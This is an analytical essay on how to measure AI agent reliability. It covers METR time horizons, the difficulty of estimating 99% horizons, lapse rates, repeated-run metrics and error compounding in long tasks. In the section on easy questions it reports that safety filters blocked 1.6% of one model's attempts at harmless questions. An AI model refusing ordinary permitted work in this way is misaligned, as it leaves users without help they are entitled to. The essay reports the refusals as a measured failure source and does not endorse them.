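Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord still slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before looking at any data, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The two curves did about equally well in Barry's tests on held-out tasks.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a similar result on a different kind of problem, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It compared METR's curve with an exponential one, the same shape as Ord's. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave 50% horizons of similar size. This agreement supports the 50% estimates, which hardly depend on the choice of curve, but not the 99% estimates, because curves that agree at 50% can still be far apart at 99%.

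These fits also can't establish how the hazard changes during a run. Zhao proves that a fitted k below 1 is compatible with a hazard that stays constant or even rises as the agent works. This doesn't affect horizon estimates, which depend only on how often agents complete tasks of each length.

### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

All three curves have success falling smoothly as human time increases, which doesn't fit the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes. Their fit replaces the straight line in METR's formula with a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces:

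log-odds of success = a − b × f(log t)

Here a is the AI system's ability, and f, the spline, converts human time into difficulty. The only constraint on f is that it never decreases. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the value that f predicts, and it shows the same flat stretch.

Most of the 95% and 99% horizons in the worked example fall in or near that stretch. On the log-logistic curve, the agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours succeeds on about 95.2% of 30-minute tasks and 99.5% of two-minute tasks, so it fails the shorter ones a tenth as often. But if tasks of these two lengths are about equally difficult, it should succeed at about the same rate on both.

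If that rate is 98.5%, the agent's 95% horizon is longer than 30 minutes and its 99% horizon is shorter than two minutes. If a new version reaches 99.2% on the same tasks, its 99% horizon rises above 30 minutes. That is more than 15 times as long as before, although the new version fails only seven fewer tasks per thousand.

The difference between the log-logistic estimate of 4.6 minutes and the constant-hazard estimate of 14 minutes may mean very little. If difficulty doesn't vary with task length in this range, both estimates imply that the agent fails about one in a hundred tasks a few minutes long. That failure rate would be more informative than the horizon.

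Nguyen and Fithian's versions predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope fit on all 12 of their measures. But the improvement came largely from systems with 50% horizons of two to 15 minutes, which have middling success rates on tasks in the flat stretch. The strongest systems pass nearly all of those tasks, and for them the spline and the straight line give almost the same fit. None of the measures specifically tested horizons above 80%, so assuming that the flat stretch also affects 99% horizons is an inference, though a natural one. The flat stretch may also be a peculiarity of the tasks METR has at those lengths.

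The time a task takes humans is only a loose guide to its difficulty. In Moss (2026), *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the 80% horizon is roughly ten times as long for a task of average difficulty for its length as for a task picked at random.

### When no 99% horizon exists

On all three curves, success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, so none of them includes a lapse rate, meaning a chance of failure that remains however short the task is. The simplest way to add one is to multiply the curve by one minus that rate. With a lapse rate of 2%, success can't exceed 98%, so the agent still has a 95% horizon but no 99% horizon.

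Even a lapse rate of 0.5% accounts for half of the 1% of failures that a 99% horizon allows. In the worked example, it reduces the constant-hazard estimate of the 99% horizon from 14 minutes to seven and the log-logistic estimate from 4.6 minutes to about two.

When Barry applied this 0.5% correction to METR's data, it predicted held-out results about as well as the standard fit, so the data neither require it nor rule it out. The figure is loosely based on research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. At a 1% failure rate, people would reach 99% reliability only on trivial tasks.

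Lapses also distort the rest of METR's curve. The log-logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so when an agent does fail some, the fitted curve becomes shallower everywhere. In its note, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. By the formula, its 99% horizon would rise from about 20 seconds to almost four minutes. A few failures on easy tasks therefore strongly influence any extrapolated 99% horizon, and the curve models them as if task length had caused them.

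#### Evidence from easy questions

Errors on easy questions help estimate a current model's lapse rate. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A person typically takes about a minute to answer. The questions come in families of four, with one original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same logic.

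The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right on all 16 attempts at a family of questions, four at each question, the average fell to 86%. An agent with an independent 99% chance of success on each attempt would do about as well, getting all 16 right 85% of the time. The single-try figures are the better measure of the lapse rate. On a single try, the models failed 2% to 4% of one-minute questions, which is more than the 1% that a 99% horizon allows.

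That range is probably too high for ordinary easy work, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model on a panel of earlier models had failed it. This left out the easy questions that every model gets right. They also gave the models no tools, so a model couldn't write a few lines of code to count letters, as an agent could.

Reliability also depends on the kind of question. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. In mathematics and rule-following, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 attempts right in 98.3% of families. Its success rate on a single attempt at those questions was between 98.3% and 99.9%, depending on how many attempts failed in the other families. An agent that works mainly with text and code could well have a lapse rate below 1%. The case for a rate that low is weaker for an agent that has to read screens or photographs.

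More reasoning reduces some kinds of lapse but barely affects others. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, the share of question families it got entirely right rose from 55% to 97.5% for mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% for questions about images. Reports of lapse rates should therefore give the model's settings as well as its name.

Some failures have nothing to do with ability. Safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts at these harmless questions, and Claude Haiku 5.5 hit its output limit before answering 2.0% of the time. Both rates are above 1%, so neither model could have a 99% horizon on this set of questions even if every answer it gave was right.

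People did worse than the best models. With only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, they answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and reviewers attributed all of the misses to human error. By the same reasoning, people have no 99% horizon on these questions either. They manage in real work partly because they check their work. A lapse rate measured on single answers is therefore a limit on what a model can do in one attempt, and an agent that can check its work might do better.

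### What it would take to measure one

METR gives several reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. In its note on the limits of its work, it says this would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the 228 in its whole enlarged suite. The extra tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time reliably. The results would also depend more on the choice of method and on any broken tasks.

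The figure of 300 matches a standard calculation. Suppose an agent's true success rate on tasks of a given length is 99%. Its chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure is 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So an evaluator who sees no failures needs at least 299 independent trials to claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent succeeds at least 99% of the time.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
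|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show 99% reliability from 299 to 473. An agent also has to be well above 99% to have a good chance of passing. One with a true success rate of 99.5% would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and even one at 99.9% would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

This gives the success rate at only one task length. The 99% horizon is the length at which the success rate falls to 99%, so finding it requires similar numbers of tasks at several lengths. If difficulty barely changes across those lengths, even that might not locate the horizon with any precision.

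The trials also have to be independent. At METR's six runs per task, 50 tasks yield 300 runs. But if the agent reliably completes those 50 tasks, the repeated runs give little evidence about whether it would complete a different one. This is why the note recommends diverse tasks. A suite of similar tasks could miss the kind that the agent fails in real use.

Errors in the test itself also affect these horizons. If 2% of the tasks are impossible because of a bug or an unfair scoring rule, even a perfect agent will score only 98%. METR warns in its note that every model's 99% horizon would then come out as zero. The scores alone don't show whether a failure came from a broken task or a lapse by the agent. Kelly and colleagues had a second model audit the failures in their exam and found that about 0.3% of all attempts might have been marked wrong unfairly. That rate is low for a benchmark,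 but it would still account for nearly a third of the failures that a 99% standard permits.

The very long tasks in METR's November update help measure a 50% horizon of days, but they barely help measure a 99% horizon of minutes. That requires more short tasks, and the main difficulty is writing 299 five-minute tasks that differ enough to expose an agent's weak spots, and making sure that almost none of them are broken. Timing people on the tasks would be easier, since one attempt at each would take about 25 hours in total, a hundredth of the time that went into METR's original study.

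## Chance failures and tasks the agent never solves

Two agents with the same average success rate can fail in different ways. In the Princeton group's example, both agents succeed 90% of the time. Agent A has a 90% chance of solving each task, while Agent B always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both could have the same success curve, so telling them apart requires running the same tasks more than once.

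The standard measure for repeated runs is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p, its pass^k on that task is p^k, and a benchmark reports the average over its tasks. Many papers also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. A user who could check results perfectly would get this success rate by retrying up to k times.

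| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One run of a random task | 90% | 90% |
| Four runs of the same task all succeed (pass^4) | 66% | 90% |
| Success within four tries, with a perfect check | 99.99% | 90% |
| One run each of four random tasks, all succeed | 66% | 66% |

Agent B never fails a task it has once solved, so a user can safely leave it alone on recurring work after one trial run of each task. Agent A would still fail one run in ten on the tasks it passed in the trial. If a perfect check triggers a retry after each failure, A is the better choice, because after four tries it leaves one task in 10,000 undone, while B leaves one in ten. Real checks miss some bad results, so A's advantage is smaller in practice.

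B's advantage also disappears on unfamiliar work, as the last row shows. A clinic, for example, normally processes each case once. If the cases differ, the share that fails depends on the single-run success rate, and pass^3 matters mainly for cases that recur in nearly the same form. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare workflows, instead calls pass^3 the operationally meaningful number because such workflows must succeed on every individual case.

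### Repeated runs of METR's tasks

Real agents fall between A and B. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded on every run of about a third of these tasks, failed every run of another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every run, only about 3% of the tasks would have had the same result in all six of METR's usual runs. Six tries at each task, with a perfect check to identify any success, would have raised GPT-5's success rate from about half to about two-thirds.

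These thirds are rough. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original study, so each third probably contains five tasks at most. Six runs also can't distinguish a task that an agent always solves from one that it usually solves, because an agent with a 90% chance of solving a task will succeed in all six runs 53% of the time.

Nguyen and Fithian found that, across METR's whole enlarged suite, the runs either all passed or all failed for 83% of the pairings of an AI system with a task. If every task of a given length were equally hard for a given system, and chance decided each run separately, the figure would be about 60%. Even that baseline is high because agents nearly always pass the shortest tasks and fail the longest ones.

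Runs could also agree because they share a fault, such as a misconfigured server on the day of the test. Zhao checked by comparing pairs of runs that started close together with pairs that started at different times. Runs that started close together showed no extra agreement. Their estimated excess correlation in the enlarged suite was −0.04, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.09. The test would usually miss a true excess of 0.1, but differences between the tasks are still the likelier explanation for most of the unanimity.

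Because runs on the same task tend to agree, repeated success is more common than it would be if runs were independent. In a 2026 analysis of METR's runs, reported by Zhao, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría compared the 50% horizon for one success with the 50% horizon for four successes in a row. The four-run horizon was shorter by an average factor of 2.33 in the original data and 2.39 in the enlarged suite. The factor would be 1 for an agent like B, which always or never solves each task, and about 7 on a typical METR curve for an agent like A, which has the same chance on every task of a given length.

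By Merlet Echavarría's factor, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a four-run horizon of a little under seven hours. On a typical METR curve, it succeeds in about 68% of single runs at that length. If its failures were all due to chance, it would succeed four times in a row only 21% of the time, rather than the 50% that defines the four-run horizon. Much of its failure rate therefore comes from tasks it fails repeatedly.

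### Repeated runs of office work

Researchers introduced pass^k to agent testing in 2024 with tau-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on the retail tasks 61% of the time in single runs, but only 25% of the time in eight runs in a row. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the eight-run figure would have been 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some of the tasks nearly every time. The more an agent's success rate varies between tasks, the further pass^k rises above the single-run rate raised to the power k. For k = 2, the difference is exactly the variance of the success rates.

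In a larger test of the same kind, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026, *One Success Isn't Reliability*) gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking or granting an employee access to an application, and ran each task 20 times. A program compared the company's final records with the correct ones, so an unwanted extra change counted as a failure. The table shows how four of the models did.

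| Model | Success rate, single runs | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 is more like Agent B and GPT-5.4 is more like Agent A. A company that tried each task 20 times and automated only those with a perfect record could automate 241 tasks with Opus 5 but only 128 with GPT-5.4. If the company could instead check every attempt perfectly and allow up to 20 tries, GPT-5.4 would complete 91% of the tasks and Opus 5 would complete 79%. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight Chinese model, differ even more. Astra has more than three times as many tasks with a perfect record as Kimi-K3, and nearly five times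 as many that it never solved.

A perfect record over 20 runs shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate on that task is above 86%. GPT-5.4 had perfect records on 128 tasks, or 25% of the total, but Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 30.6% because their formula gives partial credit, counting 19 successes out of 20 as 0.36. The difference implies that GPT-5.4 fell just one or two runs short on dozens of other tasks. Screening with fewer runs would often miss such failures, since an agent that fails one run in 20 has a 77% chance of passing a five-run trial.

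Some of the randomness comes from the test itself, because another language model plays the customer and its replies vary from run to run. Li and colleagues had two models audit a sample of these replies for claims that the customer's brief didn't support. The audit flagged 10.4% of the replies in GPT-5.4's conversations and 1.7% in Opus 5's, though human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked.

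Even a low rate of bad replies could matter over 20 runs. Suppose half the flags were right and each of those replies made a run fail. The simulated customer would then have caused about 2.6% of GPT-5.4's runs to fail, enough to produce at least one failure on roughly 40% of the tasks it would otherwise always solve. For Opus 5, about 9% of such tasks would be affected. Correcting for this would raise the number of tasks solved in every run to about 264 for Opus 5 and 219 for GPT-5.4, which would greatly narrow the gap between them. This is a worst case, since a bad reply may not make a run fail. Bad replies also wouldn't explain why the number of tasks never solved is more than twice as high for Opus 5 as for GPT-5.4.

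The same model can fail by chance on one kind of task and consistently on another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, sorts its tasks into tiers labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of the 48 "go" tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% all three times, but it never solved any of the 18 "divert" tasks. Only 2 of the 13 agents tested solved any "divert" task all three times, so a company couldn't fix this weakness just by switching models.

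Princeton's public tracker of agent reliability reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model it covers. It also reports that agents choose similar kinds of action across runs but carry them out in a different order, which may help explain the gap. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a post about the underlying study, says the researchers ran each task five times. Five runs are enough to detect large inconsistencies, but not a failure that occurs once in 50 runs.

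### A typical task and the average over tasks

METR's formula predicts the same success rate for every task of a given length. Moss's February 2026 reanalysis allows tasks that take humans the same time to differ in difficulty. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together, as examiners can do with exam questions and students. It found that a sizeable share of METR's tasks were as hard as ordinary tasks 22 times as long.

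When tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, an agent has two success curves. Moss's "typical" curve gives its chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, and the "marginal" curve gives its average success rate over all tasks of that length. The curves meet at 50%, where the effects of unusually easy and unusually hard tasks cancel out. At higher success rates, the marginal curve is lower. If an agent solves the typical task 95% of the time, an easier task can raise that rate by at most five percentage points, while a much harder one can lower it by nearly 95.

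At 80% success, the typical and marginal horizons differ by at least a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 48 seconds; METR's published figure was 15 minutes. Moss took METR's figures to be typical horizons and concluded that they overstated what agents could do at 80% success by about a factor of ten.

Thomas Kwa disagreed in the comments. He pointed out that METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length, and that its fit near one hour uses every run of every task of about that length, so the result should be closer to the marginal curve. Barry agreed. Moss conceded that "typical" was the wrong description but doubted that METR's curve was marginal either, because calculating a marginal curve means explicitly averaging over the differences in difficulty. Moss added more models and plots of both curves to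 the post, but its summary still contains the claim that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long.

Kwa has the better argument. A curve fitted to all the runs at each length estimates the average success rate at that length, however much the tasks differ. Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon the same way. The curve may have the wrong shape, but that would not mean it describes only typical tasks.

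For the newest AI model on Moss's chart, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the marginal 80% horizon was about 5 minutes and the typical one about 110 minutes, compared with METR's 42 minutes. Barry's similar statistical model, which also averages over difficulty, gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models. Barry suspected that Moss's model had treated errors in the human times as real differences in difficulty, because it included tasks whose times METR had only estimated. Moss agreed that this could explain the short horizons. Five minutes is therefore probably too low, but two careful analyses of similar data still differ more than tenfold on the same quantity.

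Someone who sends an agent a varied stream of new tasks should use the marginal curve, because the stream will include unusually hard tasks. The typical curve suits a user who can recognise those tasks and withhold them from the agent. Neither curve is much help to a company that wants to automate one task and run it every day. Agents A and B have the same marginal curve, and only repeated runs of that task will show whether the agent can do it reliably.

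### Broken tasks and wrong human times

Some tasks go unsolved because the test is faulty. If a scoring program rejects correct answers, every run fails, just as it would if the task were beyond the agent's ability. If the estimate of how long a task takes a human is too low, failures on a long task are counted as failures on a short one. Both faults flatten the curve of success rate against task length and widen the apparent gap between the 50% horizon and the horizons at higher success rates.

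If 2% of tasks at every length were impossible, the horizons read directly off an agent's measured success rates would be too short. For an agent whose true curve is a typical METR one with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 50% horizon would be 5% too short, the 80% horizon 12% too short, and the 95% horizon 45% too short, at 17 minutes instead of 31. METR has found such faults in its own suite, and *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR removed flawed tasks when it enlarged the suite.

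Human times that are too high are especially common among the longest tasks in a suite, and they lengthen the 50% horizons of the strongest agents. Barry, in a note for METR, roughly estimates that correcting both kinds of error would reduce leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%.

Those corrections would shrink a gap factor of 5 at 80% to about 2.9. On METR's curve, the gap factor at 99% would fall from about 200 to 35, and the 99% horizon of the 16-hour agent would rise from under five minutes to about 19 minutes. Bad labels could therefore account for much of the apparent gap. But Barry could not rule out that the true corrections are zero or about twice as large.

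The clearest proof that a task isn't broken is that someone has solved it. METR had to estimate human times for some tasks because nobody had completed them, but another AI model's success can also show that a task is solvable. In METR's records, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every run of a research task called "nanogpt chat rl" and of a symbolic regression task, which asks for a formula that fits some data. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run of the first and 83% of runs of the second, so neither task was broken. Both models failed every run of another task, "which does worse", and their scores can't show whether it is faulty or just hard.

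The same reasoning applies to the office tasks. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 of the 507 at least once, so at most 31 are impossible. Opus 5 never solved 106 of the tasks in 20 runs, but an agent can complete at least 75 of those. The same is true of at least 116 of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved.

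## Whether errors compound during a run

The view that errors compound is based on the formula from LeCun's slides. If an agent gets each step right with probability q, it gets all n steps right with probability q^n. At q = 99%, it completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time. To do so 99% of the time, it needs q = 99.99%.

The number of steps an agent can complete at a success rate s follows by solving for n:

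n = ln(s) / ln(q)

| Accuracy per step (q) | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 13 | none |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 100 |

If every step has the same chance of error, the number of steps an agent can complete with 50% reliability is about 69 times the number it can complete with 99% reliability, whatever that chance is. Ord's half-life model gives the same ratio because it also assumes a constant chance of failure, measured per minute instead of per step.

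LeCun uses this arithmetic to argue for pessimism, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more optimistic conclusion from it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score, but it lets the agent complete ten times as many steps in a row. Scores on short questions can therefore level off while the length of the tasks a model can complete keeps growing exponentially.

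### Equal, independent and fatal errors

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that any error is fatal. Real runs depart from all three assumptions.

Some steps are much harder than others. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models at points in long tasks where an agent has to choose how to proceed, and found that accuracy fell as the consequences of the choice lay further ahead. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting changed accuracy by only −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. For a given average accuracy, unequal steps lower the chance of completing the task. If 98 of 100 steps are certain to succeed and the other two each have a 50% chance of success, the average is still 99%, but the agent completes the task 25% of the time, compared with 37%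 if every step were 99% reliable.

Errors also lead to other errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counted 6,967 mistakes in 1,122 runs that each contained at least one, or about six per run. Language models sorted the mistakes by type. Faults in reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. An agent probably makes a bad plan and then takes several bad actions because of it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes one way this happens, in which an agent saves a flawed result, such as a table with a missing filter, and later steps use it as if it were correct.

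Not every error is fatal, either. In the 1,122 runs, agents still solved the task 30.5% of the time, and *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error. Planning puzzles come closer to the assumption that every error is fatal. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from an early wrong choice, even though the puzzles involved no chance.

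q^n underestimates the chance of success when an agent can recover from errors, and overestimates it when accuracy varies between steps and q is the average. It is harder to see how errors affect later steps in ordinary runs, because the later steps may simply be more difficult.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. The team scored each update separately, so a model that adds correctly to a wrong total makes no new error.

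The team first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of various sizes without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy q would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result, well below the model's near-perfect start. Measured turn by turn, accuracy did fall as the runs went on. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs when they did only one of the two. They struggled to keep track of the total while doing both.

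Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the team rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a flawless history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone lowers it somewhat. The more errors the team added, the further accuracy fell. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so a text full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

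Larger models such as DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and a large Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they still got worse when it did.

#### Reasoning models

Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models when reasoning was switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning, but that test was less clean because a program had to generate the flawed reasoning for earlier turns.

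Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model for getting the right result, which may weaken its tendency to continue the pattern of the earlier text. The software also deletes old reasoning between turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn. When the team read the models' reasoning, it found no references to earlier answers. The models could presumably recalculate the total from the list of words, which was still in the conversation.

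An agent doing real work often can't start again like this, because its error may have changed a file or placed an order. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that earlier experiments on self-conditioning had no environment for an error to change, and that removing an error from the agent's record can make things worse if its effects remain. The Qwen3 result is therefore good evidence that reasoning models can ignore wrong answers in a conversation, but weak evidence that their mistakes do no further damage.

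Other results from the running-total task do carry over to reasoning models. With reasoning switched on and ten words per turn, models still failed eventually, and larger ones lasted longer. Reasoning also increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the best models without reasoning could add no more than six.

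Under the q^n formula, GPT-5's 2025 result implies an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. At that accuracy, it would complete only about 98 steps with 99% reliability, even though the steps were some of the easiest possible.

The team also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tests, using other researchers' notes on failed runs. It estimated roughly, by hand, that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These figures include agents that kept repeating a mistake. An agent may do this because it never knew the right action, in which case the first error didn't cause the second.

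#### Flawless runs and average accuracy

Self-conditioning has no effect on the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first error. Suppose a model is 99% accurate until it makes an error and 50% accurate from then on. It still completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. But its accuracy at step 100, averaged over all runs, is only 68%, because most runs contain an error by then.

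A fall in average accuracy per step doesn't show that a run without errors is getting riskier, because the average includes runs that already contain errors. The hazard rate measures that risk by counting only first errors, so it is all that matters when any error is fatal. Self-conditioning, in which an agent's earlier errors make later ones more likely, matters when errors can be repaired, because it gives the agent more to repair.

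### Why a success curve can't show the hazard

Ord's revised view, that agents' hazard rates fall as a task goes on, is based on Weibull fits across tasks of different lengths. These fits can't show what happens within a task.

For example, suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a constant 50% chance of failure in each hour of human time, and half are easy, with a constant 5% chance. On average, the agent completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks, 57.6% of two-hour tasks and 49.1% of three-hour tasks. Someone who read those averages as progress through a single task would conclude that the agent's chance of failure falls from 27.5% in the first hour to 20.5% in the second and 14.8% in the third. It appears to fall because the averages mix hard and easy tasks, and at longer lengths nearly all of the successes are on easy ones.

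Zhao proves that any log-logistic curve with a steepness b of 1 or less could come from tasks with constant hazards. If tasks of the same length differ only by a factor that multiplies the hazard, each task's Weibull shape k could be b or any higher value. METR's typical curve has a b of about 0.86, so it is compatible with hazards that fall slightly, stay constant or rise steeply during a task. To rule out constant and falling hazards, a curve would need a b above 1, which means an 80% horizon more than a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

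#### What repeated runs add

Running the same task more than once helps, because both runs face the same difficulty. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice carries the same risk as completing a two-hour task once. If the hazard rises, the second hour of the long task is more dangerous than a repeat of the first, so two one-hour runs are equivalent to a single task shorter than two hours. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed is

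S(2^(1/k) × t)

where S is the success curve for single runs. For four runs, the factor becomes 4^(1/k).

Merlet Echavarría found that the four-run horizon is 2.33 to 2.39 times shorter than the single-run horizon. With a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter. The smaller factor implies a shape parameter k of about 1.6, which would mean that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of what the Weibull fits suggested.

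But this reading depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data record only whether a run completed its task, and such data usually can't show whether the assumption holds. As long as success falls with task length, a single curve can fit the results as if short tasks were the openings of longer ones, even if they aren't. A higher success rate on a longer task would refute the assumption, but if long tasks are harder from the start, the curve is only steeper, which is still consistent with it.

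### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption directly with chains of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting value and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplied the current value by the next number in one list and added the next number in the other. The first 24 steps of each 48-step problem also served as a separate 24-step problem, so the same steps appeared in a short task and a long one. The test used 100 problems, with eight runs at each length.

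With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B got every step of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs. When the task had 48 steps, it got the same first 24 right in 573 of 800. The success rate on those steps fell by 15.5 percentage points (95% interval 10.7 to 20.1), and failures more than doubled. The model did worse in the longer version on 65 of the 100 problems and better on 17.

The effect appeared again on new problems, with drops of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 points in three further comparisons. Twenty-four steps were too easy for a second model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, so the test used 48 and 96 steps. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the 96-step task than in the 48-step task, and it did worse on 85 problems and better on six. At 96 steps, 69 of its 800 runs gave no readable answer and counted as failures. Even if all 69 had got the first 48 steps right, the drop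 would have been at least 22.8 points.

#### The part played by longer inputs

A longer task has both longer lists in its prompt and more steps. To separate these, Zhao gave some runs long lists but added a sentence asking for only the first half of the values. Other runs had short lists and the same added sentence. The table splits the drop in success into parts, and a negative number means that the change raised success.

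| Change | Qwen3-8B, 24 to 48 steps | gpt-oss-20b, 48 to 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| More steps requested | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Extra sentence | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Total drop | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

Longer lists contributed most to the effect in both models and accounted for all of it in Qwen3-8B. They added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, while researchers usually study problems with long inputs at much greater lengths. They also led the model to write 42% more text, mostly reasoning. The experiment can't show whether the right entry became harder to find or the longer reasoning gave the model more chances to make a mistake. Asking for more steps made little difference to Qwen3-8B but clearly hurt gpt-oss-20b.

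The drop was uneven across the steps. With Qwen3-8B's recommended settings, the first six steps were no harder in the long task. On steps 19 to 24, the model failed 1.8% of the time when the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% of the time when it continued to step 48.

Lengthening a task can lower success on its early steps even if no step depends on another. When Zhao wrote out each sum in full, so that no step used an earlier result, Qwen3-8B's success on the first 24 sums still fell from 99.9% to about 96% as the list doubled to 48. With dependent steps, the drop was larger in percentage points but smaller in log-odds, so the comparison doesn't show whether dependence makes the effect worse.

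#### Whether the hazard rose within these runs

These experiments also recorded where the first error occurred, which shows how the hazard changed within a run. If the hazard had been constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, success over 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points below this minimum. For gpt-oss-20b, success over 96 steps was 13.2 points below the corresponding minimum. For at least some problems, then, the second half of a run was riskier than the first.

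Errors here compound more strongly than q^n describes. Self-conditioning on wrong answers can't explain this, because the measurement stops at the first wrong value. Slips in the models' reasoning might still have contributed, since a model can make and correct errors before it answers.

### What this means for METR's data

Zhao also applied the repeated-run method to METR's records. In the original data, the estimate of k was above 1 for all five of the strongest models. For GPT-5 it was about 3.3, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 8.1, using only pairs of runs that started at different times. In the enlarged suite, the estimate was above 1 for nine of the ten strongest models when all pairs of runs were included.

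That result depends on which tasks go into the estimate. When Zhao kept only tasks whose human times METR had measured, all ten intervals included a constant hazard. The main analyses gave no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model, but many of the intervals were too wide to rule one out.

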